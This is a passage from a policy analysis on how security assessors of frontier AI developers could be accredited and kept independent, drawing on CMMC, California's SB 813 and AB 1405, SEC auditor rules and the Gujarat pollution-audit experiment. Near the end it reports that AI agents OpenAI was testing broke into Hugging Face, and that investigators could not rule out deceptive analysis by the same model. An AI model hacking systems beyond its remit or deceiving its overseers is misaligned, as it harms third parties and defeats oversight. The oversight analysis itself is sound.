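On paper this is stricter than anything in CHECK or DORA. The Inspector General examined 11 of the 48 firms that the Cyber AB had authorized by September 2023 and found that the Cyber AB hadn't properly confirmed that any of the 11 had the required staff. When a firm said its assessor was an employee, the Cyber AB asked only for a business email address and checked that it matched the firm's usual format. At four firms it hadn't verified the quality lead's certificate. The Cyber AB's chief executive said it hadn't strictly enforced the certificate rule because it didn't think quality leads needed technical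 skills. It also had no signed code of conduct for two firms, possibly because the documents were lost in a change of computer systems. Without a signed code, it couldn't withdraw a firm's status for violations of the code.

DIBCAC made mistakes too. The Inspector General's staff observed three of its audits and judged every requirement independently. They disagreed with DIBCAC on only one, disabling unused accounts, but a single unmet requirement means failure, so in their judgment two of the three applicants should have failed. One of those had only two employees, and DIBCAC had reasoned that it would hardly need to disable either account. The lapse was minor and three audits are a tiny sample, but these were government examiners working from a written list, and an assessor judging an SL4 claim will have far less guidance.

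The Pentagon's chief information officer had no process for catching such errors and planned to rely on the Cyber AB's compliance with an international standard for accreditation bodies. Five of the Inspector General's ten recommendations were still unresolved when the audit came out. The law firm Wiley warned in *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks* that relying on an improperly authorized assessor could expose contractors to claims that they had defrauded the government.

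CMMC's private assessors don't have to know anything about top-tier attackers, and the Pentagon never intended them to. For its highest-priority programmes, the Pentagon created Level 3, which adds 24 requirements from a NIST publication written to address advanced persistent threats. It reserved Level 3 assessments for DIBCAC, its own assessment centre.

### The CMMC queue and the suspension

In October 2025 there were 83 authorized firms and about 567 certified assessors, according to VC3's *The CMMC Auditor Shortage*. By May 2026 ExecutiveGov was reporting 103 firms. KLC Consulting's *CMMC Assessment Bottleneck* estimates that about 77,000 companies needed assessment, while *Share Your Comments About CMMC Compliance*, from the trade association ACRA, cites a Pentagon figure of more than 100,000. Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren't Ready* (2026) reports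 that only 1,717 had a Level 2 certificate by July 2026, including a record 279 certified in the previous month. At that record pace, certifying the rest of the 100,000 would take about 29 years.

Whether assessors were the bottleneck is disputed. VC3 described waits of up to eight months. Summit 7 calculated that the existing assessors could have issued at least 2,900 certificates by July and blamed contractors for not being ready, and Secureframe largely agreed. All three sell to contractors worried about CMMC, so none is neutral. Both sides may well be right. Assessors had time to spare in mid-2026 because few contractors had booked one, but even 2,900 certificates would have covered less than 3% of the companies. According to KLC, GAO found that the Pentagon hadn't fully documented what it would do if private capacity fell short.

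The Department of War's *About CMMC* records that on 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the phase that would have made outside assessments a widespread requirement from November. The Pentagon cited the queue for assessments and costs of up to roughly $593,800 per certificate. Contractors still have to meet the 110 requirements, but they now mostly assess themselves, with some government-led assessments. Troutman's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) notes that the suspension also covers Level 3 assessments, and that officials must remove both these and the outside assessments from current contracts.

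Self-assessment can produce unreliable scores. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that contractors' scores have reached a record high, while the contractors themselves doubt them. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, criticized the old system for checking a company at one point in time. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) quotes her as saying, "Compliance doesn't equal security." She has a point, but a self-assessment every three years also checks a company at one point in time, and does so less reliably.

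More than half of those who responded to the Pentagon's request for comments supported the pause. The certificates still seem to have kept some value. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by Redspin, itself an assessor firm, already had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards one. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that in October the Pentagon's task force outlined short- and medium-term reforms.

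A scheme for frontier developers would have too few candidates to support itself through fees. Long queues and expense should not be serious obstacles, since there are only a handful of developers and $593,800 is trivial beside the cost of training a model. But the Cyber AB has a no-cost contract with the Pentagon and charges applicants fees, which works when a hundred firms hope to serve thousands of customers. Perhaps twenty people a year would take an exam for assessors of frontier developers, so a government or foundation would have to fund it.

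### The AI assurance levels

The most detailed private proposal for AI comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want outside auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims using deep access to confidential information. Theft of a model is one of the risks they would cover, along with misuse, unintended behaviour and social harms such as addiction. They rate audits by four AI Assurance Levels:

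| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the developer provides, and speaks mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential material, relies less on the developer's statements, and looks at the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted, across more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
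| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the developer | Not yet feasible |

These levels are easy to confuse with RAND's SL ratings, which describe how well a system is protected. An AAL describes how much confidence an audit deserves. A developer could claim SL4 based on an AAL-1 audit, in which case the rating would rest largely on the developer's own account.

Even an AAL-4 audit wouldn't settle whether the weights are safe from a state. It would rule out significant deception, but an honest developer can still be wrong about what an intelligence service can do. Auditors who don't know intelligence tradecraft could describe the defences very reliably, but their opinion on whether those defences would hold would be weak.

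Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and to be free of commercial and political influence. They accept that one organization may not have all of this expertise and suggest subcontracting or consortia. To check auditors' qualifications, they propose an accreditation programme with tiered certificates and endorsements for particular specialties. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" to oversee them, modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. This non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and government would approve its standards. Knowledge of state attackers would fit as one of the specialty endorsements, but someone would still have to decide what a candidate must do to earn it.

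### What an accreditation for AI developers could borrow

Several parts of these schemes would transfer with modest changes:

| Feature | Where it exists | Change for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| The accrediting agency can read assessors' reports | CHECK | The agency needs secure storage, since the reports describe how to steal the weights |
| Separate teams for intelligence and attack | CBEST, TIBER-EU, DORA | At least one member of the intelligence team needs current access to classified material |
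| Approval of the named team before each test | DORA | The authority needs test managers who can question the team's choice of attacker |
| Leg-ups for stuck testers | DORA | A former insider decides which ones are realistic |
| Assessors pass their own assessment, and a review for foreign ownership | CMMC | The standard should match the developer's, as a thief could go after the assessor instead |
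| Specialty endorsements | Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Separate ones for software, hardware, buildings, staff vetting and tradecraft |
| Findings that expire when their assumptions fail | Brundage and colleagues' proposal | A new data centre or a newly discovered method of attack should trigger a review |

The most important thing missing from existing schemes is an exam in tradecraft. Only people with current secret knowledge could set or mark it, so it would have to come from an agency such as NCSC or NSA. CHECK is a precedent because NCSC already makes the final decision on who may test. An agency could examine a candidate in a secure room and publish only the result. Outsiders would have to trust the agency's judgment, but publishing whether a person passed reveals much less than explaining why a particular design is weak. The result should expire, perhaps after two years for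 anyone who will imitate an intelligence service's current methods.

The existing entry rules would also turn away some of the best candidates. CHECK requires two test reports, and DORA requires five references from earlier assignments. Someone who spent fifteen years breaking into foreign networks for NSA may be unable to produce any of these, because the reports are classified and the networks' owners never knew about the work. A firm could qualify by pairing that person with colleagues who have ordinary references, or a former employer could confirm the relevant experience to the accrediting body without describing it. DORA's exception would already allow a bank to take on such a person.

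The existing schemes test almost nothing about hardware or counter-intelligence. DORA's testers must know something about physical break-ins and deceiving staff, but none of the schemes tests whether a person can recognise a tampered chip or tell a serious vetting programme from one that exists for show. The US national laboratories and the government agencies that vet staff have people who could write such exams. These exams may be easier to arrange than one in tradecraft, because more of the material is public.

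Finally, somebody has to check the assessors' verdicts as well as their paperwork. The Inspector General's most useful step was to sit in on three audits and make its own judgment on every requirement. An AI scheme could do the same by having a second team repeat part of an assessment without seeing the first team's conclusions. It could also plant weaknesses in a replica of a developer's network, including a compromised employee played by an actor, and count how many each applicant finds. There are so few developers and assessors that the scheme could run these checks on every firm it accredits.

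## California's independent verification organizations and auditor register

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set up California's own recognition for people who assess AI (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813 tells the state's Government Operations Agency to designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), which assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Neither law mentions foreign intelligence services, so whether an IVO knows anything about them will depend on how the agency implements SB 813.

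### Who can become an IVO

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the bill's final text along with the earlier versions. Under the final text, any person, partnership, university, non-profit or company that audits AI for someone else may apply. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, address the agency's criteria, and supply documents so the agency can check their applications.

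The agency writes the criteria itself. At a minimum, it must consider whether an applicant:

- can assess "the risks posed by an AI system or model" and identify the metrics and methods behind that assessment
- employs or otherwise engages people with "sufficient technical expertise"
- identifies and manages its conflicts of interest
- has no operational or management dependence on the company it assesses, and reaches its conclusions free of that company's control

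The law doesn't define "sufficient" or name any technical field. Its first criterion also doesn't clearly cover theft, because it concerns risks posed by the model, such as helping someone build a weapon. A foreign service that steals the weights is first a danger to the developer, and the model poses a risk only once the thief starts using it. The agency could reasonably read the criterion to include theft, but it isn't required to.

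An IVO may take money from the developer it is assessing, at reasonable market rates, if neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. The law has no specific rule on free computing credits, so the agency will have to decide when they amount to operational dependence. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate an incident involving OpenAI's models and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

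When the agency writes the criteria, it must consider existing standards and follow them where practicable. These are not much help here, because existing schemes barely test whether an auditor can judge resistance to state attackers. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The groups need not include anyone who has worked against an intelligence service, although the agency may consult "relevant" federal agencies, which could include NSA or CISA.

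### Losing the status, and why audits stay voluntary

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must take account of failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The law sets no expiry date for designations.

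Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security if it explains the redactions as far as it safely can and keeps the full version for five years. This would let an IVO use sensitive knowledge without publishing it. But the redactions also apply to the agency's copy, and the report covers general methods, not findings on any one developer. Britain's NCSC, by contrast, sees its CHECK testers' actual reports.

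SB 813 explicitly does not require developers to hire an IVO to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, evidence that an auditor followed a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive. A developer may therefore want an audit in case of a lawsuit, and a lenient assessor would serve that purpose.

### What earlier versions contained

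The first version of SB 813 to address AI would have had the Attorney General designate private regulatory organizations for renewable three-year terms, and given developers certified by them some protection from lawsuits. Organizations applying for designation needed a plan for risks that included "artificial intelligence model autonomy and exfiltration". No version came closer to mentioning stolen weights, and the drafters may well have been thinking of a model that copies itself out.

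By January 2026, a state commission had replaced the Attorney General in the bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed the June version, in which a seven-member commission would write two sets of standards. Ordinary auditors would check whether systems met a legal minimum. IVOs, which the committee called "effectively super-auditors", would judge whether a system went well beyond it.

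The amendments of 24 August removed the commission and both sets of standards, and made explicit that audits were voluntary. They also dropped the word "security" from the criteria for IVOs. An IVO previously had to be capable of assessing a system's "safety, efficacy, reliability, security, and robustness", but now had to be capable of assessing "the risks posed by" the system. The loss of the commission matters less for security work, because its seats were for two AI businesses, an academic, civil society, workers, an accountant and the Attorney General, and the academic's required experience was in AI safety.

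The final amendments removed a ban on financial dependence on the assessed company, allowed payment at market rates instead, and added the duty to show qualifications. The Legislature passed the bill on 30 August.

### The register of AI auditors

AB 1405 defines a "covered AI audit" as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with California law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out such an audit without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

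To join the register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies contact details, a list of the laws it audits against, any certificates it holds, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard procedure that explains the basis for any claims about its accuracy. Auditors don't need to pass an exam or have a minimum amount of experience. The agency publishes the information with a notice that registration isn't an endorsement.

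The rules on conduct are much stricter than the rules on entry. A registered auditor:

- may not audit a company if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence
- may not audit its own work
- may not assign anyone who worked for the company on the same subject in the previous 12 months
- must make sure the team has the skills for the job, including "any specialized expertise necessary"
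- must tell the company in writing what it found, what it didn't assess and what evidence it lacked
- must keep its records for at least ten years, and may not punish employees who report its violations

People working on an audit may not look for a job with the audited company during the audit. An earlier version of the rule would have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. Licensed accountants meet the conduct rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board handles complaints about them. The agency may investigate a complaint about any other auditor and remove that auditor from the register after giving written notice and a chance to fix the problem.

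Fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the register. For a 2025 version of the bill, the agency estimated that cost at $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If fifty auditors split the lower figure equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford but a firm of three former NSA operators probably couldn't.

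### The deadlines after Executive Order N-9-26

Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Newsom moved up most of their deadlines. His *Executive Order N-9-26* cites recent cases of AI agents defeating security protocols and hacking other companies.

| Duty | Law | Date in the law | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the application requirements, criteria and procedures for IVOs | SB 813, section 8898.1 | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
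| Open the register, set fees, accept misconduct reports | AB 1405, section 11549.82(a) | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Start issuing registration numbers and publishing auditors' details | AB 1405, section 11549.82(b) | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on covered audits by unregistered auditors | AB 1405, section 11549.82.5 | 1 January 2029 | Not mentioned, so unchanged |

The May 2027 deadline is for publishing the rules. Neither the law nor the order sets a date for designating the first IVO, so anyone planning to hire one in mid-2027 may have to wait. Auditors can join the register for 13 months before they have to be on it. All of these dates fall after Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, could change them.

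### The November report and mandatory verification

The order also required the agency to consider whether California should make independent verification compulsory. The ideas it had to review included placing IVOs inside the large developers' labs for periodic audits, and having them verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers file and check that a "kill switch" works.

The agency published its response, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out the main recommendations. The state would write baseline standards for all AI companies, and companies would need independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design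 its own successors.

This would need the Legislature's agreement, and it would undo the main compromises of August, when the Legislature gave up state-written standards and kept audits voluntary. Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

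None of the headline recommendations is about theft by foreign states. The four outside experts named by the governor's office are a former technology product leader and three professors who work on AI, technology and policy. The office lists no experience of intelligence work or network defence for any of them. Industry pressure also focuses on other risks. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for compulsory third-party testing of models for four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In such a list, "cybersecurity" mostly means what a model could do to other people's computers. If this kind of verification becomes compulsory, most of the paid work will be in testing models, and firms will hire people to do that.

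### The Business Software Alliance's objection

The strongest criticism of SB 813's standards for assessors came from the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association that opposed the whole bill and whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. It wrote to the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, on 25 August that the bill "provides few objective minimum qualifications". The bill doesn't require applicants to have a minimum amount of experience, a record of similar work, accreditation from a recognised body, or independently validated methods. The association also objected that the bill gave the agency no real test for whether an applicant's methods were technically sound, and warned that customers and courts would trust a state designation anyway.

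McNerney's reply, in effect, is that the agency will provide the rigour. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the law as a voluntary and flexible framework with requirements to ensure that IVOs have appropriate expertise, credible methods and independence. The last edits also partly met the objection. Applicants must now demonstrate competence and provide supporting documents, and the agency considers whether they meet the criteria. Under the 24 August text, it would have considered only whether they were capable of meeting them.

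The association is right that the text still contains no minimum of any kind. Its motives are mixed, since in the same letter it argues for companies' own impact assessments over third-party audits. Its proposed minimums would do little to ensure that auditors can judge resistance to state attackers. A firm could meet them all without knowing anything about intelligence services. The minimums could also exclude former insiders whose past work is classified, as the entry rules of CHECK and DORA can. Leaving the criteria to the agency at least allows it to ask for relevant experience.

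### An imaginary applicant

Suppose a non-profit called Alder applies in the summer of 2027, and the agency's criteria closely follow the law's wording. Alder has thirty researchers who are excellent at finding out what AI models can do, but none of them has worked for an intelligence service or defended a network against one.

| What the agency considers | Alder's evidence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
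| Qualifications that show competence | Published evaluations of a dozen leading models | Pass |
| Ability to assess the risks posed by a model, with metrics and methods | Its own tests for hacking and bioweapons skills | Pass |
| Sufficient technical expertise | Thirty machine-learning researchers | Pass, unless the agency asks which field |
| Management of conflicts of interest | A written policy, and fees that don't depend on results | Pass |
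| Independence | No shared managers, and it pays for its own computing | Pass |

Alder becomes an IVO and deserves the designation for the work it does. But the law doesn't divide the designation into specialties, so a developer could hire Alder to judge an SL4 claim and announce that a state-designated organization had confirmed it. Alder's staff might never think to ask whether a foreign intelligence service had recruited any of the developer's employees.

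SB 813 wouldn't stop Alder from taking the job. AB 1405's rule on specialised expertise might, but it applies only to covered audits. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since the start of 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that addresses the security of unreleased weights. An audit of whether a developer has the controls to comply with that act would probably be covered, but a private opinion on SL4 for an insurer or a customer probably wouldn't be.

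Even for a covered audit, Alder decides whether its own team is good enough. The agency would normally step in only after a complaint, and the people best placed to notice the problem are former insiders, who may never see the report. The audit could also mislead people even if Alder is honest. Alder could disclose in the limitations section that it hadn't considered recruitment by foreign intelligence services, and the developer could leave that section out of the press release.

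The agency could close most of this gap without new legislation. The four criteria are only a minimum, so by May 2027 it could add a criterion for judging protection against theft, require applicants to name the kinds of work they are competent to do, and publish their answers beside each designation. Under AB 1405, it may also adopt further professional standards on competence.

The agency should also check the opposite case. A firm of three former NSA operators might be among the country's best judges of an SL4 claim, yet it would struggle to show expertise in "the risks posed by an AI system or model" and would have few benchmarks to list. Alder would meet the law's wording more easily. The two could work together, because the law lets an IVO engage experts it doesn't employ. Until the agency publishes something more specific, a buyer should ask any IVO for the names and work histories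 of the people who will do the work.

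## Independence rules from financial auditing

An assessor who knows how a foreign service would steal a model may still soften the verdict, because the developer pays for the assessment and decides whom to hire next year. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest. The United States tightened its rules for them after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the previous year's audit and $27 million for other work, and Andersen could have lost both kinds of business in a serious dispute over the accounts.

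Congress responded with the U.S. Congress' *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which created the PCAOB to inspect and discipline audit firms. Most of the detail on independence is in Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The general test in the text published by the SEC (2021) is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of "objective and impartial judgment". More specific rules follow from it:

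| Rule | What it requires | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| No financial interest | The firm, the people on the audit and their immediate families may not own any shares in the client directly, and the client may not invest in the firm | Auditors who gain when the client's share price rises |
| Banned side services | The auditor may not sell the client ten kinds of service, including bookkeeping, valuations, outsourced internal audit and legal work | Auditors who check their own work, or go easy on the audit to protect a bigger contract |
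| No contingent fees | The fee may not depend on the result | Auditors who get paid for good news |
| Partner rotation | The lead and reviewing partners leave after five years and stay away for five; other audit partners leave after seven and stay away for two | Auditors who have grown too close to the client's managers |
| Waiting period | Members of the audit team must wait at least a year before taking a senior financial job at the client | Auditors who are hoping for a job, and former colleagues who know how to steer an audit |
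| Audit committee approval | A committee of the client's board approves the auditor's work in advance | Managers who choose the person checking them |
| PCAOB inspection | Yearly for firms with more than 100 public clients, and at least every three years for the rest | Poor audits that nobody outside the profession reviews |

The waiting period can last almost two years, because the SEC counts back from the start of the current audit. The PCAOB can suspend a firm or fine it up to $15 million per violation if the firm acted knowingly, recklessly or with repeated negligence.

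### Evidence from financial audits

Research on side services is mixed. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought more side services from their auditors. But *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no link between fees for these services and an auditor's willingness to warn that a client might fail.

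Rotating audit partners has better support than rotating audit firms. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors in China corrected the accounts more often in a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first year. Knowing that a successor will soon read the files seems to make partners more careful. But changing the whole firm loses knowledge of the client. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraud was more common in the first three years of an audit firm's relationship with a client.

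Inspection also seems to improve audits. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with others whose governments barred it from inspecting them. The auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses and gave more warnings that clients might fail.

None of this research is experimental, and companies that choose a lenient auditor may differ in other ways from those that don't. Compliance is a separate problem. TXCPA's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022) criticised the SEC for revising its rules in 2020 without considering whether audit firms were obeying the existing ones.

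The rules are changing again. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, denied in June 2026 that the agency was trying to weaken them, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*. But Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026) reports that the SEC has proposed exempting most listed companies from having an outside auditor test their internal controls. Those tests are the part of a financial audit most like a security assessment.

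### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who hires and pays auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit since 1996. The plants in the study hired and paid private auditors, who were supposed to visit three times a year, measure emissions and send a report to the regulator.

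This system already had safeguards. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

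The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 233 of them moved to a new arrangement and 240 stayed with the old one. Under the new arrangement:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
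- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old arrangement, whose auditors weren't expecting it. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% of them over it. The auditors had reported 73% of the plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

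The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of plants just under the limit for particles when the true share was 14%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the pool paid them, so better firms joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cut their water pollution. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, and it had cut off the water or power of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study. Accurate reports probably mattered to plants because the regulator could act on them, whereas a developer that volunteers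 for an assessment in California faces no comparable threat.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them produced the effect. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this change helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency if they weren't assigned at random. A fee below the cost of the work would encourage auditors to skip it. The three-year limit on each firm had clearly not been enough by itself.

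The Gujarat package would be harder to copy for AI developers, for two reasons. First, a college could repeat a pollution reading with the same instruments, but nobody can measure whether an intelligence service would succeed against a developer. A second team or a set of planted weaknesses would catch an assessor who missed or hid a known problem, but not one who was too optimistic about a secret method of attack. Second, Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms to assign. With three qualified firms and five developers, random assignment would still stop a developer from choosing a firm for its likely verdict, but each firm would know it was likely to assess the same developer again.

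### Which rules a small pool could bear

The bans on financial interests and contingent fees apply directly to assessors of AI developers. An assessor has no professional need to own a developer's shares. Rule 2-01 gives people who inherit or are given shares 30 days to sell them, but shares in a private company can take longer to sell. The holder should stay off that developer's assessment until the sale is complete. The requirement for approval by a board committee also applies. A developer's head of security shouldn't choose the person who grades the security team, and the committee should receive the full report.

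A complete ban on selling other services to the developers being assessed would exclude many of the best assessors. Incident-response firms and cloud companies know about state attackers because they sell protection against them, often to those same developers. A narrower rule would bar an assessor from judging anything it designed, installed or monitors, but let it do unrelated work for the developer if the board approved and the assessor published its fees for both the assessment and the other work. Audit firms registered with the PCAOB already have to list their fees from each client, with audit and other work shown separately.

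The number of assessors that rotation requires depends on whether developers let them move to rivals. Suppose five developers each need six assessors with hands-on experience of top-tier attacks, or 30 in total. If assessors can move from one developer to another every five years, the same 30 people can keep rotating, and even the low estimate of 45 available Americans is enough. But each assessor knows in detail how one company protects its weights, so developers might bar their assessors from working for a rival for the next five years. The scheme would then need 60 people, which is 40% of the middle estimate of 150 and more than the low estimate.

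The SEC has a better rule for small firms, which exempts a firm with fewer than five public audit clients and fewer than ten partners from partner rotation if the PCAOB reviews each of the affected audits at least once every three years. Most security assessors would be about that size. An oversight body could let them keep the same people on a developer for longer in return for regular inspection, if its inspectors had clearances and understood the work. The five-year limit would rarely matter for threat-led tests, because the testers' knowledge goes out of date sooner.

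The waiting period is the rule most likely to deter potential assessors. Developers are among the main employers of former intelligence staff, and some people would refuse a job as an assessor if it barred them from working for a developer for a year or two. The SEC's requirements for the largest audit firms include a weaker rule. Staff must report at once when they start negotiating a job with a client, and the firm must take them off the audit and review the work they have done on it. California's AB 1405 goes a little further and bans auditors from seeking a job with the client until the audit is over.

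Under the SEC's rules, someone who leaves a client for its auditor may not help audit the years in which they worked there. This makes sense for accounts, which close every year, but a secure network can stay in use for a decade. Security assessments therefore need a stricter rule, under which a developer's former employees may not assess a system they helped build while that system is still in use.

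Even with all these rules, assessors would depend on very few customers. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when one listed client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running. A specialist firm that worked equally for all five developers would get 20% of its income from each. Most firms would have fewer clients, so losing one could put them out of business. Rules about shares or side services cannot fix this dependence, because it comes from the assessment fee itself.

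### FedRAMP and CMMC

The two American security schemes regulate conflicts much more lightly than the SEC does. Both concentrate on firms that check their own work. CMMC bars people from taking part in the assessment of a contractor they helped prepare for one in the previous three years. FedRAMP lets a firm both advise and assess cloud companies, but not assess a service it helped prepare.

| | SEC rules for auditors | FedRAMP | CMMC |
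|---|---|---|---|
| Advising and assessing the same client | Ten banned services | Not on the same cloud service | Not within three years of preparing the client |
| Rotation of people | After five or seven years | None | None |
| Who chooses and pays | The client, through its audit committee | The cloud company | The contractor |

The CMMC rule on advice is probably the better model for AI developers because it is simple and leaves a consultant free to assess any other company. But it would need firmer enforcement than the Cyber AB gave CMMC's code of conduct. Neither scheme does much about an assessment firm's desire to be rehired, the incentive that corrupted the audits in Gujarat.

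### METR's investigation of OpenAI

An assessor can depend on a developer without taking a fee. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy. METR did accept free credits for using OpenAI's models through its API, and used about $400,000 worth.

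The investigators needed the credits because they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and too little time to read them. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the investigators couldn't rule out that its analysis was deceptive. OpenAI also controlled how fast they could work. It raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third.

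The dependence went beyond money, because OpenAI also set the dates under investigation and selected the transcripts. It could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work, and it commented on the draft's emphasis and tone. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security breach, the subjects closest to a security assessment. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists the security firm CrowdStrike among the outside advisers OpenAI engaged to validate its key findings.

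In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit that METR's work relies on good relationships with AI companies. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in the future. They write that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

Both sides handled much of this well. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and supplied more data when they said their dataset was incomplete. The report opens with a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and it discloses the credits, the edits and the conflict. Few commercial security reports disclose as much. But a reader still can't tell which judgment calls favored OpenAI, and the arrangement would have complied with a rule that covered only fees.

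Free credits can also make an assessor careless about its own security. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used a large amount of credit. According to The Stack's *How a vibe-coded app let hackers use $600k worth of AI tokens*, METR didn't notice because its access was free.

For a security assessment, the simplest remedy is to require every developer to give any properly appointed assessor a fixed amount of computing power, at a speed agreed in advance. The developer couldn't reduce it after seeing a draft. The assessor should also analyse part of the evidence with another company's model, on machines that the developer doesn't control. The developer would still need to remove details that could help a thief, but an outside body with security-cleared staff should settle disputes over what to cut.

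### Who pays and who chooses

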